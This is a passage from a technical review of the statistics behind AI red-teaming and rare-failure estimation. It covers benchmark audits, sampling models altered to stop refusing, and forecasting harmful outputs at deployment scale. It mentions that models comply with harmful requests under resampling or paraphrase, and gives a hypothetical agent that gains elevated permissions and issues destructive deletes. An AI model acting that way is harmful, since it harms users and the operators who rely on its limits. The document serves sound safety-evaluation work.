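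They then considered evidence from outside the test. Even if a company has met its target in ten projects out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives it only an 11 in 12 chance of doing so in the next. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real program or its real surroundings. Adding such evidence to a clean test justifies more confidence, but in their view not dramatically more.

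Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

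Redundancy does not avoid this problem, because its benefit depends on how often the redundant versions fail together, and measuring that takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, every version fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system fails about once in 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that if failures are not independent, the chance of a system failure could be as high as about 1% in a single hour. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

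Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Language models partly fit this exception, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once and finish in days. Demonstrating nine nines of reliability would still take three billion queries without a failure. If each query cost an assumed one cent to run and score, the test would cost $30 million, and the result would apply to only one version of the system. Testing an agent on tasks that take hours would cost far more.

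According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industry standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini thought it wiser to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need software that reliable. They cited British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure, and running that many is realistic for many systems.

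### The miles a driverless car would need

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

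That is the best case, and it gives only an upper bound on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths. If its cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that it might be better to count crashes than deaths. Crashes are much more common, so about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars would cover in a year of ordinary driving. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. This is a sensible way to get an answer sooner, but it assumes that the share of crashes that are deadly is no larger for driverless cars than for human drivers. An AI evaluator who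 counts mild failures to learn about severe ones makes a similar assumption.

Zhao and colleagues also pointed out that if a company's cars caused a death during testing, the company would have to change the design, and the miles already driven might not apply to the new one. They showed that prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. Their method requires 69 million clean miles if there is a strong and justified belief that the cars are far safer than people, compared with 476 million if that belief is weak.

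### How far a clean test moves the odds

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave, and developers often report that their red-team tests produced no harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, measures how much such a result should change someone's mind. The method compares two possible failure rates, a higher one, p_u, and an acceptable one, p_s, which is usually half as large. A clean test is more likely at the lower rate, so it shifts the odds towards that rate. After n clean trials, the odds of the higher rate against the lower one are multiplied by

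Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

A value of 0.5 halves the odds, and a value of 1 leaves them where they were. To bring the odds down by a chosen factor τ, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s).

For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, with τ = 0.5, the formula gives 138 prompts. If someone starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely and all 138 prompts produce no failures, the odds of the higher rate against the lower go from 1:1 to 1:2. The probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to 33%.

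| Odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of | Higher rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds must fall before release depends on the stakes. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds that a system is unsafe and thinks that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should release the system only if the odds have fallen by a factor of 100.

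These numbers also depend on the two rates being close together. If the alternative to a 1% failure rate were a system that never fails, the evaluator would need only half as many prompts. Reducing the odds of the 1% rate twentyfold would then take 299 clean trials, the same number the rule of three requires for two nines.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a full run without failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who began by giving the higher rate a 50% chance would still give it a 44% chance.

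### When one failure outweighs a clean test

A single failure among those 520 prompts would multiply the odds by 1.54 and raise the 50% to 61%. It would move the odds further than a clean test would, in the opposite direction. Kaur calculates the rate at which the two results carry equal weight:

p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), where r = p_s / p_u.

With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this is about one in 750. When the higher rate is well below that, a test without failures provides almost no evidence. If the higher rate is one in 100,000, such a test changes the odds by about 0.3%, while a single failure nearly doubles them.

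According to Kaur, a clean test is stronger evidence than one failure when the higher of the two failure rates being compared is above one in 750. This does not mean that a developer may set one failure aside. At a rate of 1%, an evaluator would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, and at 0.5% between two and three. Seeing just one therefore divides the odds of the higher rate by about seven, and seeing none divides them by about 14, so both results count in the system's favour. A failure counts against the system but is weaker evidence than a clean test only when the higher rate is between one in 750 and one in 375.

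Kaur also points out that a failure others can reproduce settles the separate question of whether the system can produce that output at all. For a very rare failure, no number of prompts without a failure can settle this.

### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur then applied the arithmetic to eight public test suites. The table gives the results for five of them, assuming that every prompt is an independent trial.

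| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean test | Chance of a clean test if the system fails 1 in 1,000 | Chance if it fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1 in 84 | 78% | 98% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1 in 105 | 73% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1 in 134 | 67% | 96% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 in 174 | 59% | 95% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 12% | 81% |

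Seven of the eight suites are large enough that a system that fails once in 100 uses has less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. None is large enough to do the same for a system that fails once in 1,000 uses. When failures are rarer than that, an evaluator should expect to see none whether or not the system is safe. The suites are even weaker at comparing two systems. If one system fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, XSTest has a 15% chance of detecting the difference and SafetyBench has a 59% chance.

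The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite. Kaur assumed the failure rates, and the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Kaur also claims that no feasible benchmark can provide useful evidence about sufficiently rare failures. With at most 100,000 prompts, a test without failures cannot even halve the odds that a system has the higher of two failure rates if that rate is below about one in 72,000. The mathematics is sound, but the ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. For a developer who can afford ten million prompts, the limit is a hundred times lower.

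### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

A test without failures is informative only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. When failures are rare, an unsafe system will usually pass a test made of ordinary prompts too, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. Instead of adding prompts, evaluators can get stronger evidence with less effort by using a procedure that makes unsafe systems fail often and safe ones rarely.

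Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure produces a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it does so in a safe one. These replace p_u and p_s in Kaur's formula. Suppose a team of expert attackers breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a new system, the odds that it is unsafe shrink by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or nine. An evaluator using passive prompts, with failure rates of 0.1% for unsafe systems and 0.05% for safe ones, would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shrink the odds as much.

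The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign also depends on how often the team breaks safe systems. If a second team breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns by this team are weaker evidence of safety than one by the first team. If it breaks 90% of both, its failures provide no information about whether a system is safe. Kaur concludes that the attack success rate, which red teams usually report, is the wrong measure of a test's worth.

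These percentages are illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To measure q₁, evaluators must test how often the procedure catches a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be safe. A failed attack is evidence about whether a weakness exists, but does not by itself give the failure rate in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, evaluators need other methods that work with fewer samples.

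The evaluator must also count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the one before, has carried out one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed and nothing carried over. Counting each message as a trial would exaggerate the evidence by a factor of up to 100.

### A thousand prompts that are worth fewer

The rule of three and Kaur's results require trials that are at least nearly independent, and benchmark prompts often aren't. Benchmark developers tend to write a modest number of templates and generate variations on them. A model that refuses one request for a bomb recipe will probably refuse the same request in slightly different words, so the second refusal adds little information.

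In the extreme case, 1,000 prompts consist of ten requests with 100 paraphrases each, and the model treats every paraphrase of a request alike. The evaluator then has only ten independent trials, so if there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, not 0.3%. Running one prompt 100 times has the same problem if the model gives much the same answer every time.

Real cases usually fall somewhere between this and full independence. Survey statisticians describe them with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if paraphrases of a request are no more alike in their results than unrelated prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m prompts per cluster, the effective sample size is

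n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For 1,000 prompts in ten clusters of 100, a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same cluster gives an effective sample size of 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 92 independent prompts. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 20. AdvBench's 520 prompts would have an effective sample size of about 153 if they fell into clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1.

In the first example, putting the effective sample size into the rule of three gives a bound of 3/92, or 3.3%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the effective sample size formula describes how clustering affects the variance of an estimate, not the chance of seeing no failures. The recommended alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from cluster to cluster. For the same ten clusters and the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 1.3%, more than four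 times the 0.3% that an evaluator would report after ignoring the paraphrases.

Outsiders can rarely make this correction. Kaur looked at nine public documents about leading models and found only one result with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the nine gave enough information to calculate the correlation.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were harmful. The observed rate per response was between 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, and 1.2%, if all five were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, because they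 receive single responses, and Anthropic could have published it without more tests.

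## Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

A model that refuses a harmful request may comply if someone sends the same request again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in five open models, using the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The requests were plainly worded and included no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

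They first collected one response per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Then they sampled 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, so that the model could also choose less likely tokens. A language model judged every response.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
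|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on a single response, but they differed by ten percentage points with repeated sampling. Some of the rise in every row may come from the higher temperature rather than from repetition.

Judging errors could also explain part of the result. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if the model never fails. This judge's error rate was probably lower, since it flagged at least one response to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, their rate on that model was at most about one in 50,000 responses. At the same rate, false alarms would explain less than a quarter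 of the result for Llama-3.1-8B.

A query's elicitation probability, written q(x) in the formula for the failure rate, is the chance that a single attempt produces a failure. This probability is evidently small for many of these requests. Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes a million samples per query, or 313 million for all 313 requests.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

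Importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events, can avoid much of this cost. It has four steps:

1. The evaluator alters the model so that it fails more often. The altered copy is the proposal model.
2. The evaluator sends the query to the proposal model n times, and the judge marks the failures.
3. For each failure, the evaluator calculates how likely the original model was to write exactly that response, and divides this by how likely the proposal model was to write it. The result is the failure's weight.
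4. The evaluator adds up the weights of all the failures and divides by n.

If P(y) is the probability of response y under the original model, Q(y) its probability under the proposal model, and h(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

q(x) = Σ P(y) · h(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y) / Q(y)] · h(y).

The left-hand sum averages over the original model's responses, and the right-hand sum averages over the proposal model's, with the weight P(y)/Q(y) correcting for the difference between the two models. The sums are equal as long as the proposal model can produce every failure that the original can.

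Both models assign a probability to each token, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the original model opens with "Sure" in 1 of every 1,000 responses, the proposal model does so in half of its responses, and both choose the remaining tokens with the same probabilities. A harmful response that opens this way has a weight of 0.001/0.5, so it counts as 0.002 of a failure.

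Now take a query with a true elicitation probability of one in 10,000, a proposal model that fails on one response in ten, and a budget of 500 samples. In the ideal case, the proposal model makes every harmful response exactly 1,000 times more likely, and every failure has a weight of 0.001. The evaluator should see about 50 failures, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 is one in 10,000, the right answer. The relative standard error is

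√(0.9 / (500 × 0.1)) ≈ 13%.

For 500 samples from the original model, it is

√(0.9999 / (500 × 0.0001)) ≈ 447%.

Those 500 plain samples have a 95% chance of containing no failures. If they contain one failure, the estimate is one in 500, which is twenty times too high. Plain sampling would need about 555,000 samples to reduce the error to 13%.

Real weights are far from constant. If two models differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 100 tokens, the differences multiply to a factor of about 130. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a formula for the variance that shows the cost of uneven weights. In terms of relative error, it is

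(relative error)² = (1 − r + χ²) / (r · n),

where r is the proposal model's failure rate and χ² is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. In the example, χ² was zero. If the weights had a spread of seven times their average, χ² would be 49 and the relative error would rise from 13% to about 100%. That is what 10,000 plain samples would achieve, so the saving would shrink from more than 1,000-fold to 20-fold.

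### How well the estimates match direct counts

Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They build the proposal model by shifting the original model's internal activity away from refusal, then blend the altered model with the original to keep the two similar. A stronger shift produces more failures but also more uneven weights, so they try several settings on a tenth of the requests and use the best one for all the requests.

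Most estimates based on 1,000 samples per request from the proposal model were close to direct counts from 10,000 samples of the original model. The method also worked for two milder failures, flattering the user and inventing facts, each tested with 20 leading questions.

The check is much stronger for common failures than for rare ones. At an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, the expected direct count is about ten, and a count of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly one in 2,100 to one in 540. At one in 10,000, the expected count is one, and the interval for a count of one runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The researchers also left out requests whose direct count was zero. This would exclude about 37% of requests with a true probability of one in 10,000, and the direct estimates for the rest would be too high on average.

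Some published estimates are far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated elicitation probability of about one in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst paraphrase. Direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful responses. It did not confirm the one in 8 million estimate, but even if that estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the wording made a very large difference. An evaluator who measures one phrasing precisely may still know little about how the model handles the same request in other words.

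### Reaching one in a billion

Importance sampling should save more samples as failures get rarer. Plain sampling needs a number of samples proportional to 1/p, where p is the failure probability, while the number importance sampling needs depends mainly on how often the proposal model fails and how even the weights are. Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion).

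Their method, iterative unalignment, trains the proposal model in small steps. Failures are at first too rare to train on, so the training rewards a related signal that is easier to observe. A penalty keeps the proposal model from moving too far from the original, and the researchers adjust the penalty based on how uneven the weights become.

For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. This figure comes from the events that were easiest to verify, which the researchers chose because they could establish the true probabilities independently. These events concerned whether particular tokens appeared in the output and were not safety failures.

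The estimates are also rough. For the rarest events on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates had errors within a limit that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Such an estimate could separate one in a million from one in a billion, but not show whether a new version fails half as often as the old one.

The choice of training signal also matters. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. Training can reward the delete command alone, since every failure of this type includes one. The proposal model will then waste samples on deletions without elevated permissions, which takes extra time but does little harm to the estimate. A signal that leaves out some of the ways to fail is much worse, because the proposal model may almost never produce those failures.

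### When the proposal model misses a way of failing

Suppose the original model again has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, split equally between two kinds of failure, A and B. Each then has a probability of one in 20,000. The proposal model still fails on one response in ten, but almost always with A. It produces B only once in 10,000 responses.

In about 95% of tests with 500 samples, B never appears. The evaluator sees about 50 type A failures with equal weights, calculates a relative error of 13%, and reports a failure rate of one in 20,000, half the true rate. In most of the remaining tests, B appears once. Its weight is 0.00005/0.0001, or 0.5, a thousand times the weight of an A failure, which raises the estimate to about one in 950, more than ten times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every individual estimate is wrong, and when B doesn't appear, the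 evaluator can't tell from the result that the estimate is too low.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found errors like these in practice. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write secure code, then used automatic checks to identify failures and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. For each task, they calculated the share of failures found by direct sampling that also appeared among the proposal model's failures.

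On one task where the share was zero, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of about 1.2 in 10,000, but two versions of importance sampling gave estimates 77 and 62 times too low. The upper end of the 95% interval around the lower estimate was only 2% of the direct count. On another task with a share of zero, one version gave an estimate 11 times too high, although direct sampling had found only five failures there. When the share was above 90%, importance sampling usually came within about 50% of the direct count.

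An evaluator can't calculate this share without first finding the original model's failures by direct sampling, which importance sampling is meant to avoid. Evaluators can partly address this by building several proposal models in different ways and comparing their estimates. A large disagreement would reveal a problem, but the estimates could also agree because all the proposal models miss the same failures.

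### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Another approach measures how the failure rate changes between an unsafe version of a model and the safe one. In logit path extrapolation, Pernice and Aranguri mix the scores that Qwen 3 4B and a copy of it that no longer refuses give each possible next token. A mixing parameter α runs from 0 for the unsafe copy to 1 for the original. They measure the failure rate at values of α where failures are common, fit a straight line to its logarithm, and extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original's failure rate.

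If the failure rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α. Extending the straight line gives a rate of 0.1% at α = 0.9 and about one in 3,200 at α = 1, the original model. If the true rate instead falls tenfold for every 0.15 increase after α = 0.7, the original model's rate is one in 10,000, and the estimate is about three times too high. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings.

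They report matching plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples, but for ranking requests by failure rate, not for estimating the rates themselves. They selected HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times out of 100, then divided them into those it answered at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it never answered. They tested how well each method's estimates distinguished the two groups, so a method whose estimates were always ten times too high would still score perfectly.

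Their method also beat importance sampling, but they used the unsafe copy itself as the proposal model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well importance sampling performs with those steps.

ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, gets its extrapolation from a single set of samples. It compares a model before and after safety training and exaggerates the difference in the unsafe direction. On this scale, the safety-trained model is at α = −1, the earlier model at α = 0, and larger values are less safe. The researchers choose one value, α*, by measuring how far the outputs have moved from the earlier model's, which requires no judging. They then judge 1,024 outputs at that value. If a share r of them are failures, the estimated rate at another value β is

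r · exp[s · (β − α*)],

where s is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. They calculate s from the token probabilities of the failures already sampled, by averaging how quickly each one becomes more likely as α increases.

In one test, the model had to complete a function that compares two secret codes. A plain comparison counts as a failure because the time it takes can leak information about the codes. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 completions failed, or about 12%. If s were 1.5, the rate for the safety-trained model at β = −1 would be 0.12 × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about three in 100,000. A 10% error in s would change this estimate by a factor of 2.3, because s is multiplied by the extrapolation distance of 5.5 in the exponent.

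Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, the lowest of them a few in 100,000. ALE was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases. It did much better than importance sampling where the altered model missed ways of failing. On the task where importance sampling was more than 60 times too low, ALE's estimate was 1.3 times the direct count. But another ALE estimate was five times too high on a task where importance sampling was nearly right, and a third was about eight times too low.

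Since the two calculations use the same samples, an evaluator can run both with little extra work and investigate when the results differ. All this evidence comes from one model writing short pieces of code, so it is unclear how well ALE would work for harmful advice or long agent tasks.

### Splitting promising responses

Splitting methods break a rare event into a series of less rare ones, and they don't need an unsafe model. If a response has to pass four stages before it becomes a failure, and one in ten of those that reach each stage gets through it, the failure rate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. An evaluator can estimate each of the four probabilities from a few hundred samples by copying the responses that got through the previous stage.

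*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this idea to partly written responses. Suppose 1,000 responses are under way, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and ten look as if they might turn harmful. The program copies from those ten until it has 500 and cuts the other 990 down to 500. The first 500 share the ten's original total weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. If five of them end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary samples would contain only 0.1 failures on average.

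The estimate is correct on average no matter how the program picks the promising responses, but picking badly makes it less precise. In a test with a small story-writing model, a toxic story counted as a failure. The reference rate, 1.24 in 100,000, came from about a million direct samples and so rests on only 13 failures.

When the program picked responses by the judge's toxicity score alone, the method was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling. Half-finished stories contain little evidence for the judge to score. When the program first grouped responses by the model's internal activations and later switched to the judge's score, the best version was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. Even then, the spread between repeated estimates was larger than the failure rate.

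Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B and report smaller errors than with Angell and colleagues' method, but their version of that method seems to have been weak. On requests for disinformation, 2.3% of its samples were failures, compared with 2.6% for the original model, so altering the model had not made failures more common.

Splitting has a clearer advantage when the scoring rule changes. After sampling, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for failure, which raised the reference rate in one test from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Their method reused the old samples and had errors between 1% and 14%, while two methods with proposal models built for the old rule were off by about 60%. Safety requirements change often enough for this to save evaluators a good deal of work.

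### Estimating from inside the model

All the methods so far need to observe failures somewhere. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early study of the problem in language models, also tried methods that don't. The paper estimated how often a model's most likely next token, on randomly generated inputs, would be a particular target token, which stood in for a failure.

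The experiments used tiny models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, including Spanish words and fragments of Python code. The true rates came from running 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and the target tokens were chosen to have probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, so few that plain sampling would miss almost all of these events.

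Two of the four methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the target token. The other two fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and estimated the rare event's probability from the tail. The simpler of these fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and it did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

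The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the internal state for each input into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns n real states into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs could yield about 4.3 billion. The method works only if the two parts are independent. It performed better than the bell curve but worse than both forms of importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because a search can fail completely. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but one can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes a similar argument about catastrophic failures too rare for a red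 team to find even once.

In the Center's example, a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all unusually large. If each feature is unusually large 1% of the time, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, when the features are independent, but 1% when they always rise together. The Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

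*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the independence assumption with splitting, applied to the model's internal states. The method moves in stages towards states that would produce the target token. It still relies on a fitted distribution of normal internal states, and if the fit is poor in the tail, the estimate will be wrong however many samples the evaluator takes.

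### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

The usual rules for scoring these methods' estimates work badly for tiny probabilities. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million. An estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while the error for an estimate of one in 100,000 is 81 times as large. An evaluator who says the failure never happens therefore gets a better score than one who overestimates its rate tenfold.

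Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. This asymmetry suits safety work, where underestimates are usually more dangerous. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which many methods often return. Wu and Hilton avoid this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates. Parulekar and Liu object that the correction uses the true probabilities, which are unknown in real use.

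Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite:

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The exponent α sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates, and values above 1.5 penalize underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 2 and ε a thousandth of the true rate, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 993, which is severe but still allows a comparison between methods.

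The best method can depend on the choice of loss. When the loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates about equally, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalizes underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer that bias, but it would distort a comparison of two versions if its size differed between them.

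### Failures that cluster in a few inputs

Sometimes most failures come from a small share of the inputs, and evaluators can save samples by testing those inputs more often. Kim, Gu and colleagues studied this in 2026 by filling templates for grade-school maths problems with different numbers. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For one template, about 82% of Gemini's failures came from certain inputs, such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43.

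Kim and colleagues wanted to distinguish 99.9% accuracy from 99.999%. With uniform sampling, measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million inputs. They instead learn which inputs tend to cause failures, sample those more heavily, and reweight the results. They report needing up to 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling.

The weights here are ratios of input frequencies, which the evaluator chose and therefore knows exactly. Longer responses don't make the weights more uneven. The evaluator also needs only the model's answers, so the method works on closed models such as Gemini.

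Failures outside the cluster can still be hard to measure. Suppose the overall failure rate is one in 100,000 and 82% of failures come from one input in 1,000. The failure rate within that cluster is 0.82%, so a thousand samples from it should find about eight failures. Among all other inputs, the rate is about 1.8 in a million, and measuring it takes as much work as before. An evaluator who skips those inputs will underestimate the total by 18% in this case, or by far more if the search missed a second cluster.

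An evaluator can list every possible input to a maths template and easily check the answers, but can't do either for harmful requests. Templates for harmful requests could vary the topic and wording, but the resulting failure rate would apply only to those templates.

### Access to the model

Most of these methods need more access to the model than an outside evaluator usually has.

| Method | Lowest rates tested | Reported saving over plain sampling | Access needed |
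|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | About 10⁻⁴ | 10–20 times | Model weights |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | 10⁻⁹ | Over 800 times for rates below 10⁻⁷ | Model weights |
| Logit path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | About 10⁻⁵ | Up to 30 times, for ranking queries | Token scores of the model and an unsafe copy |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | About 10⁻⁵ | About 1,000 judged samples instead of up to hundreds of thousands | Token probabilities before and after safety training |
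| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | About 10⁻⁵ | About 2 times in the story test | Internal activations |
| Sampling of failure-prone inputs (Kim and colleagues) | About 10⁻⁵ intended | Up to 156 times | Answers only |

The reductions in sample size are not directly comparable, since the researchers used different models, failures and measures of success. It is also easy to overlook the extra outputs some methods require. In ALE's tests on short pieces of code, about 14,000 outputs were judged, but about 50,000 were generated because of the search for a suitable α.

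A developer has the weights of its own models and often has less safe versions left over from training, so it could use any of these methods today. An outside auditor with ordinary access to a closed model could use only the last method or plain sampling. Giving auditors the weights would remove this restriction, but for the methods that need an unsafe version, someone would also have to build or keep one. At a leading laboratory, that version would need strict security.

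Rare failures are even harder to estimate in longer tasks. Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling only on single messages to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, but they describe how to extend it to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights from each turn. An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in a task, and each can make the weights more uneven. The method would then need either many more samples or a proposal model that differs from the original at only a few decisive points.

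## Forecasting failures at the scale of real use

An estimate of a query's elicitation probability applies only to that query. A deployed model receives millions of other queries, and some are likely to be more dangerous than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to predict how dangerous those queries will be in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

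Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 queries that ask for a dangerous recipe. A count of failures doesn't distinguish between these queries, but the model might have a one in a million chance of complying with one of them and a 1% chance of complying with another. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as an evaluator tries more queries. If it rises steadily, the evaluator can extend the trend to numbers of queries too large to test.

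### Extending a line from the riskiest queries

The method has five steps:

1. The evaluator measures the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. The evaluator turns each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Each score gets a rank frequency, the estimated share of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the next.
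4. The evaluator fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithms of their rank frequencies.
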